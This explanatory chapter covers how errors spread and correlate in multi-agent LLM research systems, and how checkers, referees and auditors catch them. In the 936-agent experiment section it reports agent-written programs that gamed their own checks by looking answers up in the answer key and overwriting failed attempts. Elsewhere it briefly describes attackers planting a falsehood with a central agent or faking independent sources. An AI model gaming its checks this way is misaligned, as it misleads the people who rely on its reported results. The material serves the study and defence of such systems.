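### How a planted falsehood becomes consensus

Xie and colleagues studied how errors spread by planting one false claim in a team and counting how many agents had adopted it after each round of messages. An agent that mentioned the claim in order to reject it did not count. They then fitted a model much like those that epidemiologists use for infections:

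$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1 - s_i(t)\big)\Big[1 - \prod_{j \to i}\big(1 - \beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$. The product runs over every agent $j$ whose output agent $i$ reads. The spread rate $\beta$ is the chance that one output passes the claim on, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim after adopting it. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one output passes the claim to an agent that has not yet adopted it.

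The team's error coverage is the average of $s_i$ over all its agents. Xie and colleagues define false consensus as coverage that stays above a set threshold for several rounds in a row.

| Layout | Spread rate $\beta$ | Recovery rate $\delta$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layered, each layer reading the one before | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links within layers | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
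| Decentralized | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The recovery rates are the most worrying numbers because they mean that agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it. In the decentralized layout, each message was much less likely to pass the claim on, but every agent received many messages, and nearly all the agents eventually adopted it. The curves fit the observed averages closely, but this is limited support for the model, since many models with two adjustable parameters can follow a curve that rises and levels off.

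The place where the error starts makes a large difference. The following figures apply the centralized rates to an invented team of one lead agent and four subagents, in which the subagents read only the lead agent's messages:

| Round | Coverage if a subagent starts with the claim | Coverage if the lead agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 91% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |

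A subagent's claim spreads only if the lead agent accepts it, while a claim that starts with the lead agent reaches every other agent in the first round. The lead agent's outgoing connections therefore matter most, and Xie and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit this by planting a falsehood with a well-connected agent. In a system like Anthropic's, a subagent stops after sending its report, so the claim cannot spread back to it. The claim spreads to new subagents through their briefs, as in the Halvek example.

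The model also provides an early warning. A small error should grow if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $A$ is the table of who reads whom and $\rho(A)$ is its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back into each other. For the invented team, $\rho$ is 2, which gives 1.34 on the left and 0 on the right. When agents almost never drop a claim, practically any layout with a feedback loop will exceed the threshold, so the test is not much help in choosing between such layouts. It can also give false reassurance. A strictly one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, but a falsehood at its start can still travel to the end.

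Xie and colleagues found that, across six widely used software frameworks for agent teams, small errors grew, teams were sensitive to mistakes by central agents, and agreement became hard to undo after several rounds. As a defense, they propose software that sits between the agents without changing how they are connected. It records which earlier claims each new claim came from and intervenes when an error starts to spread. In at least 89% of runs with this software, the error did not take hold.

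The record of descent would probably be useful even without the automatic intervention. If someone discovers that the Halvek factory is not making chips, they can use the record to find every brief and conclusion that relied on the claim that it was. An agent still has to check the original news item to discover that the claim is false, and it is more likely to do so if the brief links to the item and describes the opening as one subagent's unchecked finding.

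### Why the score fell along another chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. Language models (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct) answered in turn questions from ten fields, each seeing the original question and all the earlier answers. The experiment covered 500 chains with 1,250 answers.

In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. (A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported.) Dividing the last score by the first gives an amplification factor of 0.644, and a factor below 1 means the score fell along the chain. This is a third meaning of "amplification", so the factor can't be compared with Kim and colleagues' figures.

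Factual accuracy slipped at the same time, from 0.789 to 0.769. To see how both can happen, it helps to know how the score works. Software splits each answer into separate claims and gives each one a score:

$$r = \frac{(1 - s) + \lambda\psi}{1 + \lambda}$$

The similarity $s$ measures how close the claim is in meaning to the nearest fact in a reference collection. The term $\psi$ measures how much the claim resembles known types of hallucination, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. The software averages $r$ over the claims in the answer, then combines the average with a rating from a language model.

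A score of 0.422 therefore does not mean that 42% of the claims were false. A claim can also be very similar to a reference fact and still be wrong. "The factory opened in 2025" and "The factory opened in 2026" differ by one digit. Later agents may have moved the answers closer to the reference material in wording and content without making more of the statements true. The two results fit that explanation but do not prove it. Accuracy fell by only two percentage points, so the safer conclusion is that the extra agents did not improve it.

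The two studies also used different measures. Xie and colleagues followed one false claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over everything in an answer. An average can improve even if a particular false claim remains. For example, if an answer has ten claims, four of them false, and the next agent adds five true ones, the false share falls from 40% to 27% even though all four false claims are still there.

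The agents probably also had different opportunities to correct an error. A model given a general-knowledge question and two earlier answers may notice, from what it learned in training, that one of them is wrong. One of Xie and colleagues' examples of a false claim is about which version of a program a project requires. An agent is unlikely to recognize that kind of error from general knowledge and needs to look at the project. Xie and colleagues' agents also reread each other's output over repeated rounds, so a claim could come back to an agent through several others, whereas the chains in *Hallucination Cascade* were short and ran in one direction.

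A lead agent will probably reject a subagent's report that Germany has no car industry, but it will most likely accept a report that Halvek's factory opened in March, because it has no relevant knowledge to check it against. Recent and obscure facts are the usual reason for starting a search, so the most important findings are often the ones the lead agent is least able to judge from memory.

A team's builders can test this on their own system by taking a question whose answer they know, changing one fact in a subagent's report, and letting the run continue. Doing this about 20 times, with some changes that contradict common knowledge and others that can be detected only by checking the source, will give a rough estimate of $d$ for each kind of error. They should count a change as caught only if the final answer does not rely on it, because the false sentence can disappear while a conclusion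 based on it remains.

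## Judging agreement and dissent among agents

When a lead agent can't judge a finding from memory, it may rely on whether several subagents report the same thing. Agreement is strong evidence if the subagents used different material and reasoned separately, because unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer. It is much weaker evidence if they read the same page, run on models with the same blind spots, or saw each other's answers first. The reports can look identical either way, so the lead agent needs to know how each subagent reached its answer.

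### Three reports and one web page

Suppose three subagents report that Halvek will double its output next year. Before reading the reports, the lead agent gave the claim even odds. Suppose also that each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each report multiplies the odds by four:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{reports})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{reports})} = 1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

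Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of 98%. This multiplication assumes that the reports are independent given the truth, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing from one report about the others. If all three subagents summarized the same web page, the second and third reports add nothing, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. If two subagents shared a page and the third used a separate source, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%.

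Rereading a page has some value because subagents sometimes misread. Three matching summaries make it more likely that the page contains the claim, but they are not evidence that the claim is true.

It can be hard to tell that reports have a common origin. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a coordinated group can use several identities to make one claim seem to come from independent sources. Separate documents can also share errors if their writers used the same AI tool. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a question with two possible answers, on which a share $s$ of the papers repeat one AI's answer. The other papers are independent, and each is right with probability $q$. If the AI is wrong, the majority of papers is right only if

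$$q(1-s) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad s < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

When $q$ is 0.8, the limit is 37.5%. If 35 of 100 papers repeat the AI's error, about 52 of the other 65 are right and still form a majority. If 40 repeat it, only about 48 of the other 60 are right, and an agent that reports the majority view will report the error. This result is theoretical, and nobody knows the real shares, but it shows that a majority can be wrong even when most of the papers are independent.

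### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of opinions

The main mathematical argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. If they vote independently, the majority is right with probability

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

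If each voter is right 70% of the time and voters err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%. The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

Without independence, the guarantee no longer holds. The dependence that matters is between errors, because accurate agents will often agree simply by being right. Suppose two subagents separately answer 100 questions with known answers, and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 questions. If both are in fact wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors is

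$$r = \frac{0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

Comparing the average of a group's opinions with an average of independent opinions shows how much the group's opinion is worth. If each opinion has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the average of $n$ opinions has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$. An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent opinions has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$.

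$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent opinions. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which here is 2. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of only 0.1, which counts as about ten independent voters.

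The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. It also describes only how much the average varies, so it can't give the probability that a particular majority is right. That probability requires a model of how the errors coincide. In a simple model, each agent is right 80% of the time. On a fraction $r$ of questions, all the agents give one shared answer, and on the rest they answer independently. The table shows how likely a claim with even prior odds is to be true if every agent endorses it.

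| Agents, all in agreement | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% | 82% | 80% |

When agents' answers have a correlation of 0.2 or 0.5, agreement among ten agents is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Ten independent agents that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only 11% of the time, so when ten agree, they are probably giving a shared answer. Real questions do not divide neatly into those that agents answer independently and those where they share an answer, but a lead agent should be suspicious of a large team that never disagrees.

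Correlation does the most damage when it makes most agents wrong at once. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, but one question in ten has a misleading page at the top of the search results, and on those questions they are right only 30% of the time. A single agent is right on 75% of all questions. The majority vote of a very large group is right on almost every ordinary question and wrong on almost every misleading one, so its accuracy is about 90%. *Odds Law* proves more generally that as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a shared cause leaves agents less than 50% likely to be right.

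### How often different models make the same mistake

Subagents that read different sources can still draw the same wrong conclusion. The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, with more models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

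Models from the same developer shared more errors, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points on these two sets after controlling for other characteristics. More accurate models also shared more errors, even if their developers and designs differed. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of the agreement. But a shared mistake misleads a lead agent just as much whether it comes from a tempting option or from the same training data.

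Software engineers faced the same problem forty years ago, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The average version failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, but at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

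AI models asked to act as judges show much the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With independent errors, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

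All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. Unanimity was a useful signal, but it fell well short of the near certainty that nine independent votes would give. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

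Forecasts can be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5. Some of this correlation comes from the events, because a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

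A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that some of the agents gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Whether mixing models helps

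Not all pairs of models are this similar. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated from what each of 62 tasks required. The weaker models deviated on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the two best, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12. With 62 tasks, the true correlation for that pair could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36, which is still well below the weaker models' average.

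Lower correlation between models' errors doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using software to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

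How often two agents accept the same false claim depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 25% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 13% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 7%. Replacing a good model with a weaker one from another company can therefore increase the share of false claims that both agents accept, even if their errors become less correlated.

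A group of the most accurate models can do worse than a more varied group with lower average accuracy if the accurate models share errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example of this, and proves that choosing the most accurate models is best when errors are independent. A builder needs to measure both accuracy and shared errors on questions like the ones the system will face.

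Giving agents different evidence can help even when they use the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers used the same model but received different examples and context from recordings of city council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was more accurate than any of the three. Research subagents can differ in a similar way if they search different collections.

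### When agents see each other's answers

Showing agents each other's answers can make them agree even if they use different models and sources. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after seeing invented answers attributed to other models. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers that models changed to the invented wrong answer.

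| What the peers said | General knowledge | Difficult science | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Most wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| All wrong | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| All wrong, with a brief reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |
| All wrong, expressing certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to give up. But a third of the correct science answers that models had kept when one peer was wrong still changed when four peers were wrong. Models switched most often on facts they could not work out for themselves. On the short factual questions, they switched 77.5% of the time when the answer was a number, 74.4% when it was a date, and 59.8% when it was a person's name. Research subagents are often asked for numbers and dates.

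Small effects of this kind can build up as more agents take part. Herding means agents follow earlier choices instead of their own judgment. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting a well-known 2006 experiment on music downloads. Agents took turns choosing four of 48 newly generated songs by title, reading the lyrics, and deciding which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents did not see other agents' choices. Another 16 populations of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations each song already had, and eight of those populations also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

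When agents could see how often each song had been chosen, every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents chose independently, and populations that started out the same ended up with different hits. In all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. In the original human experiment, later choices moved back toward the songs people liked independently in 15 of 16 groups, but the AI populations showed no consistent correction.

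More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison is approximate because the people listened to real music and chose what to download. The songs also had no correct ranking, so the experiment shows that early choices can determine a group's verdict, but not how often this leads to a factual error.

A related experiment reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* found the same tendency. One at a time, agents saw the whole group's choices and chose again. Most models tended to adopt the more popular option without being instructed to agree.

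Communication can also correct errors. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied over 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, discussion made the groups more accurate, and agents with the right answer had the most influence. This fits Hussain and Nielbo's results, because an agent can work through a mathematical argument itself but usually has to look up a date or a sales figure.

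### A lying source and a fact that only one agent has

A lead agent has to decide when to believe one agent over several others. Two experiments that Anthropic described in August 2026 show why a general rule to be more trusting or more skeptical does not work.

The first experiment tested whether an agent notices that a source is lying. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted informants whose reports partly overlapped. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and the instructions never mentioned that a source might be unreliable. Because of the overlap, lies would eventually contradict honest reports, so a careful agent could identify the liar and ignore it. As the lying rate increased, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models on the route decisions fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed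 near 85%.

In the second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two investments. The facts known to all four agents favored the worse option. Additional facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and voted. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of the Mythos 5 groups, but in only 17% to 36% of groups running on other models, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the groups that chose the worse option had enough evidence but failed to use it.

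More skepticism helps in the first experiment because a report that conflicts with the others may be a lie. In the second, the important fact also comes from one agent and conflicts with what the others believe, so the same skepticism would lead them to discard it. Suppose the facts everyone shares favor supplier A by 4 to 1, and one agent has found a company filing that favors supplier B by 20 to 1. If the others take the filing at face value, B leads by 5 to 1. If they distrust it because only one agent has seen it, and count it as 3 to 1, A still leads by 4 to 3.

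These cases differ in whether the filing is genuine, which a general instruction can't settle. Hussain and Nielbo found the same limit when they tested five prompts meant to make models less easily swayed. The prompts that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them less likely to accept corrections. On the general-knowledge test, models given the most effective prompt kept 7.9 percentage points more correct answers under pressure from wrong peers, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections from peers who were right.

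Asking models to reason through the question first was the exception. It helped on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where they could often work out the answer. On these subjects, models kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Reasoning didn't help with questions that depended on recall. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking up the answer to help with those, but did not test this.

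### What a lead agent should do

The lead agent should count original sources instead of reports. Suppose five subagents report that waiting times for Halvek's chips have fallen. Three rely on news articles based on one press release, one uses a distributor's delivery data, and one uses a carmaker's accounts. The claim has at most three independent sources. If each source again multiplies the odds by four, the odds should be at most 64 to 1. Counting all five reports separately would give 1,024 to 1.

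The lead agent should also collect each subagent's answer and evidence before any discussion, as a centralized system does by default. If agents can talk to each other, the software should save their first answers and show them without a running count of votes. An agent may have good reason to change its answer after discussion, but the lead agent should count the change as new support only if that agent found new evidence.

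A second subagent that rechecks an important claim should run on a different model if an equally accurate one is available. The lead agent can also ask each subagent to judge the claim and its opposite separately. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two agents both accept that waiting times rose and that they fell over the same period, both have made a mistake. But the test can't detect agents that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

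When subagents disagree, the lead agent should check the evidence before siding with the majority. In Anthropic's second experiment, one agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so subagents should report their facts as well as their verdicts. If one report conflicts with the rest, the lead agent should open that report's source. Assigning an agent to disagree doesn't replace checking the evidence. Hussain and Nielbo found that adding a dissenter with the right answer helped models keep their correct answers considerably, but adding one with a different wrong answer hardly helped.

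Discarding reports because they contradict the draft answer is especially risky. Kuhle's model includes an AI reviewer that accepts every paper that agrees with it and only some of those that disagree. Suppose 80 of 100 independent papers are right and the reviewer is wrong. If it accepts a fifth of the papers that disagree with it, it accepts 16 correct papers and all 20 incorrect ones, so the false answer becomes the majority view among accepted papers.

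If the lead agent can't resolve a disagreement, it should include the disagreement in the final answer. For Halvek, it could write that three sources report shorter waiting times, while one carmaker's filing, which covers a different kind of chip, reports no change.

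## Setting one agent to check the others

When reports conflict, a lead agent should open the original source, but this takes time and fills the agent's context window. Many systems therefore give the job to a checking agent. The checker's usefulness depends largely on how much it differs from the agent it checks. If it reads the same text and sources and runs on the same model, it will probably make many of the same mistakes.

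| Check | What it can catch | What it shares with the work | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the text | Contradictions, gaps in the argument | The text, including its omissions | A false statement that fits the rest |
| Opening the cited sources | Misquotations, lost caveats | The author's choice of sources | Errors in the sources, better evidence elsewhere |
| Searching afresh without seeing the answer | Poor or outdated sources, missing findings | The question, and often the search tool | Pages the tool does not return |
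| Rerunning the code | Numbers the code does not produce | The code and data | A correct calculation of the wrong thing |
| Using a different model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | The material it reads, and much training data | Mistakes that most models make |
| Structured debate | Arguments that an opponent can refute | The evidence the debaters have | A persuasive error that nobody looks up |
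| Machine-checked proof | Any invalid step | The formal statement and its definitions | A formal statement that differs from the claim in the text |

Some checks are more likely than others to catch the false finding that Halvek's factory opened in March 2025, which a subagent based on a news item about a ceremony. Rereading the final answer will not reveal the mistake, and neither will recalculating the change in waiting times, which will confirm the six weeks. A checker that opens the news item may notice that it describes only a ceremony. A fresh search for when the factory started making chips, done by an agent that has not seen the answer, is most likely to catch the mistake.

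Using a different model can strengthen any of the other checks, but that model still depends on what it reads. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarizes one team's experience in a protein-design competition. The team's separate reviewing agent helped, but it could not guarantee a correct result because it shared assumptions with the other agents.

A machine-checked proof is the strictest check, because a program such as Lean verifies every step from the stated assumptions, but few research conclusions can be proved this way. Large groups of agents can now produce such proofs, though someone still has to compare the formal theorem with the one in the paper. Torres points to an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication in which the two theorems differ.

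### One hundred claims and two checkers

A checker can accept a false claim or reject a true one. Suppose subagents report 100 claims, of which 10 are false. A checker that catches 70% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones will accept 3 false claims and reject 9 true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Rejected | 7 | 9 | 16 |

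If the lead agent deletes all 16 claims the checker rejects, the share of false claims falls from 10% to 3.6%. But nine of the 16 are true, so the agent deletes more true claims than false ones.

In general, the share of accepted claims that are false is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

where $b$ is the share of claims that were false to begin with, $d$ is the share of false claims the checker catches, and $f$ is the share of true claims it wrongly rejects.

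Now suppose a second checker, just as accurate, examines the 84 accepted claims. Its value depends on which mistakes it makes:

| Second checker | False claims left | True claims left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| Misses the same 3, and wrongly rejects another 10% of true claims | 3 | 73 | 4.0% |
| Makes its mistakes independently | 0.9 | 73 | 1.2% |

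If the second checker misses the same three false claims as the first, it doesn't improve the result and can make it slightly worse by removing true claims. Yet every remaining claim now has two approvals, which makes it look more reliable. Correlated errors limit the value of combining checkers, just as they do for agents that vote.

### Referees with and without the code

An experiment with 936 AI agents suggests that AI referees that read only the text reject many sound papers. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, describes the experiment, in which 35 human laboratories ran the agents. Over twelve weeks, the agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Maier (2026) describes the results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

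One laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. Since an objection was nearly as likely for a corrected draft as for a broken one, it multiplies the odds that a draft is broken by only 1.1, although 16 drafts are too few to estimate that ratio precisely.

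Testing criticisms with code gave much clearer results. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. About half of the major criticisms were decisive, but the text alone did not show which ones. The 16 drafts and the 276 criticisms came from separate exercises, so they cannot be used to compare how often the two kinds of referee catch errors.

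Reading the code also helped catch problems. When the referees stopped during a credit outage, the journal's AI editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program verified answers by looking them up in the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. A referee who saw only the paper would have had little chance of noticing either.

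Rerunning an analysis does not show whether its results were interpreted correctly. When agents recomputed main findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. But of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% wrongly treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol wrote five papers, and a reviewer running on Claude Opus 5.5 recomputed the results in each first draft. The reviewer found problems of interpretation in all five, and the first agent fixed them. Before assessing each study, the reviewer was instructed to write down what it expected to find based on the title and research question, which makes a surprising result easier to notice.

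Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) emphasized another result of the 936-agent experiment, that the agents' papers were more rigorous than human papers but less novel. That comparison needs some caution because the judges were two Gemini models that read only the text. In the same project, all 21 text-only judge configurations the researchers tested failed a simple test involving scrambled text.

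### How much an automated auditor catches

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both catches and false alarms for CrossAudit, a system that combines ordinary software checks with an AI auditor from a different company than the model that did the work. The table gives the AI auditor's results. An item counts as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

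| Material | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code, 20 readings by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code, task described as the whole problem, 8 readings | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, task described as one step, 8 readings | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Data tables, 4 readings | 46.4% | 2.9% |

The general-code faults were unusually hard to catch because each program had already passed the tests the auditor could see. A single reading caught only 10.7% of them. More readings caught more faults but also produced more false alarms, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

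The two rows on scientific code cover the same programs. When the instructions described the whole research problem, the auditor objected to some correct programs because they solved only one step of the problem. Instructions that named that step as the task nearly halved the false alarms. A research checker likewise needs to see the subagent's brief, or it may reject a good report for leaving out another subagent's work.

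Another of Dong's experiments shows how two kinds of check can complement each other. It used 74 small reports, each with a program and a log, and a faulty copy of each set of files. Software that traced every number back to its source flagged all 49 faulty copies in which the files disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in every file. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000.

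The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports. Eight of those objections correctly identified unintended mistakes, and the other four were wrong.

Ordinary software flagged 92 of 140 faulty data tables, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The auditor noticed that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometers could not have an average radius of 1.6. That average turned out to be in the wrong unit. But the auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a few lines of code can find.

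Dong discloses that Claude, working as a research agent under Dong's direction, designed, ran, analyzed and wrote up these studies. Claude also rated some of the results while knowing the hypotheses, and no human rated any. GPT-6 Astra reviewed every report, although it was also one of the auditors being compared. Judgments about whether the auditor had a good reason for an objection depend on the ratings, but the main catch rates do not, because tests or planted faults determined which items were faulty.

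The project's own reviews show the limits of checking. The reports needed between three and 21 rounds of review, and the second-to-last round always turned up something substantive. In one study, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times. Automated checks missed the error because they tested whether the program was the same in every condition, which it was. The reviewer also missed it, and the research agent found it only when a displayed program gave the result that its tests were supposed to reject.

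Every review prompt also stated the study's claimed result. When the agent left it out, the reviewer raised six substantive problems that six earlier rounds had missed. This is weak evidence for blind review, since the reviewer's files still contained the result and another ordinary round might have found the same problems.

### Co-Scientist's reviewers and tournament

Google's Co-Scientist uses specialized agents to propose scientific hypotheses and check them in several ways in sequence (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). A Generation agent writes hypotheses, a Reflection agent reviews them, and a Ranking agent compares them. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 in the paper's tests.

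The Reflection agent first does a quick review without any tools, to discard hypotheses with obvious flaws. It then searches the literature to do a full review of those that pass. In a deeper review, it breaks the hypothesis into assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and judges each separately. If one is false, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it or can be corrected. It can also check whether the hypothesis explains known results better than existing theories do, or go through a proposed experiment step by step to find where it might fail.

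The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs. For the top-ranked ones, it simulates a scientific debate over several turns before choosing a winner. Lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points under Elo, a rating system best known from chess. In its standard form, the rules are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

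Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings and $E_A$ is hypothesis A's expected chance of winning. $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, $R_A'$ is A's new rating, and $K$ controls how much one match can change that rating. A hypothesis rated 1,400 has a 76% chance of beating one rated 1,200, so it gains far fewer points if it wins than it drops if it loses.

Another agent tries to improve the leading hypotheses. Its revisions enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision cannot overwrite a good idea. A separate agent summarizes recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts. This can help reviewers catch common problems, but a mistaken criticism would also reach all those agents.

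The ratings show which hypotheses win comparisons that Gemini judges, so one hypothesis comes first even if all of them are wrong. Searching for outside evidence makes the system's reviewers more independent, but mainly on questions that a search can settle. The Reflection agent rated the novelty of already published ideas 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, search barely improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.643 to 0.651.

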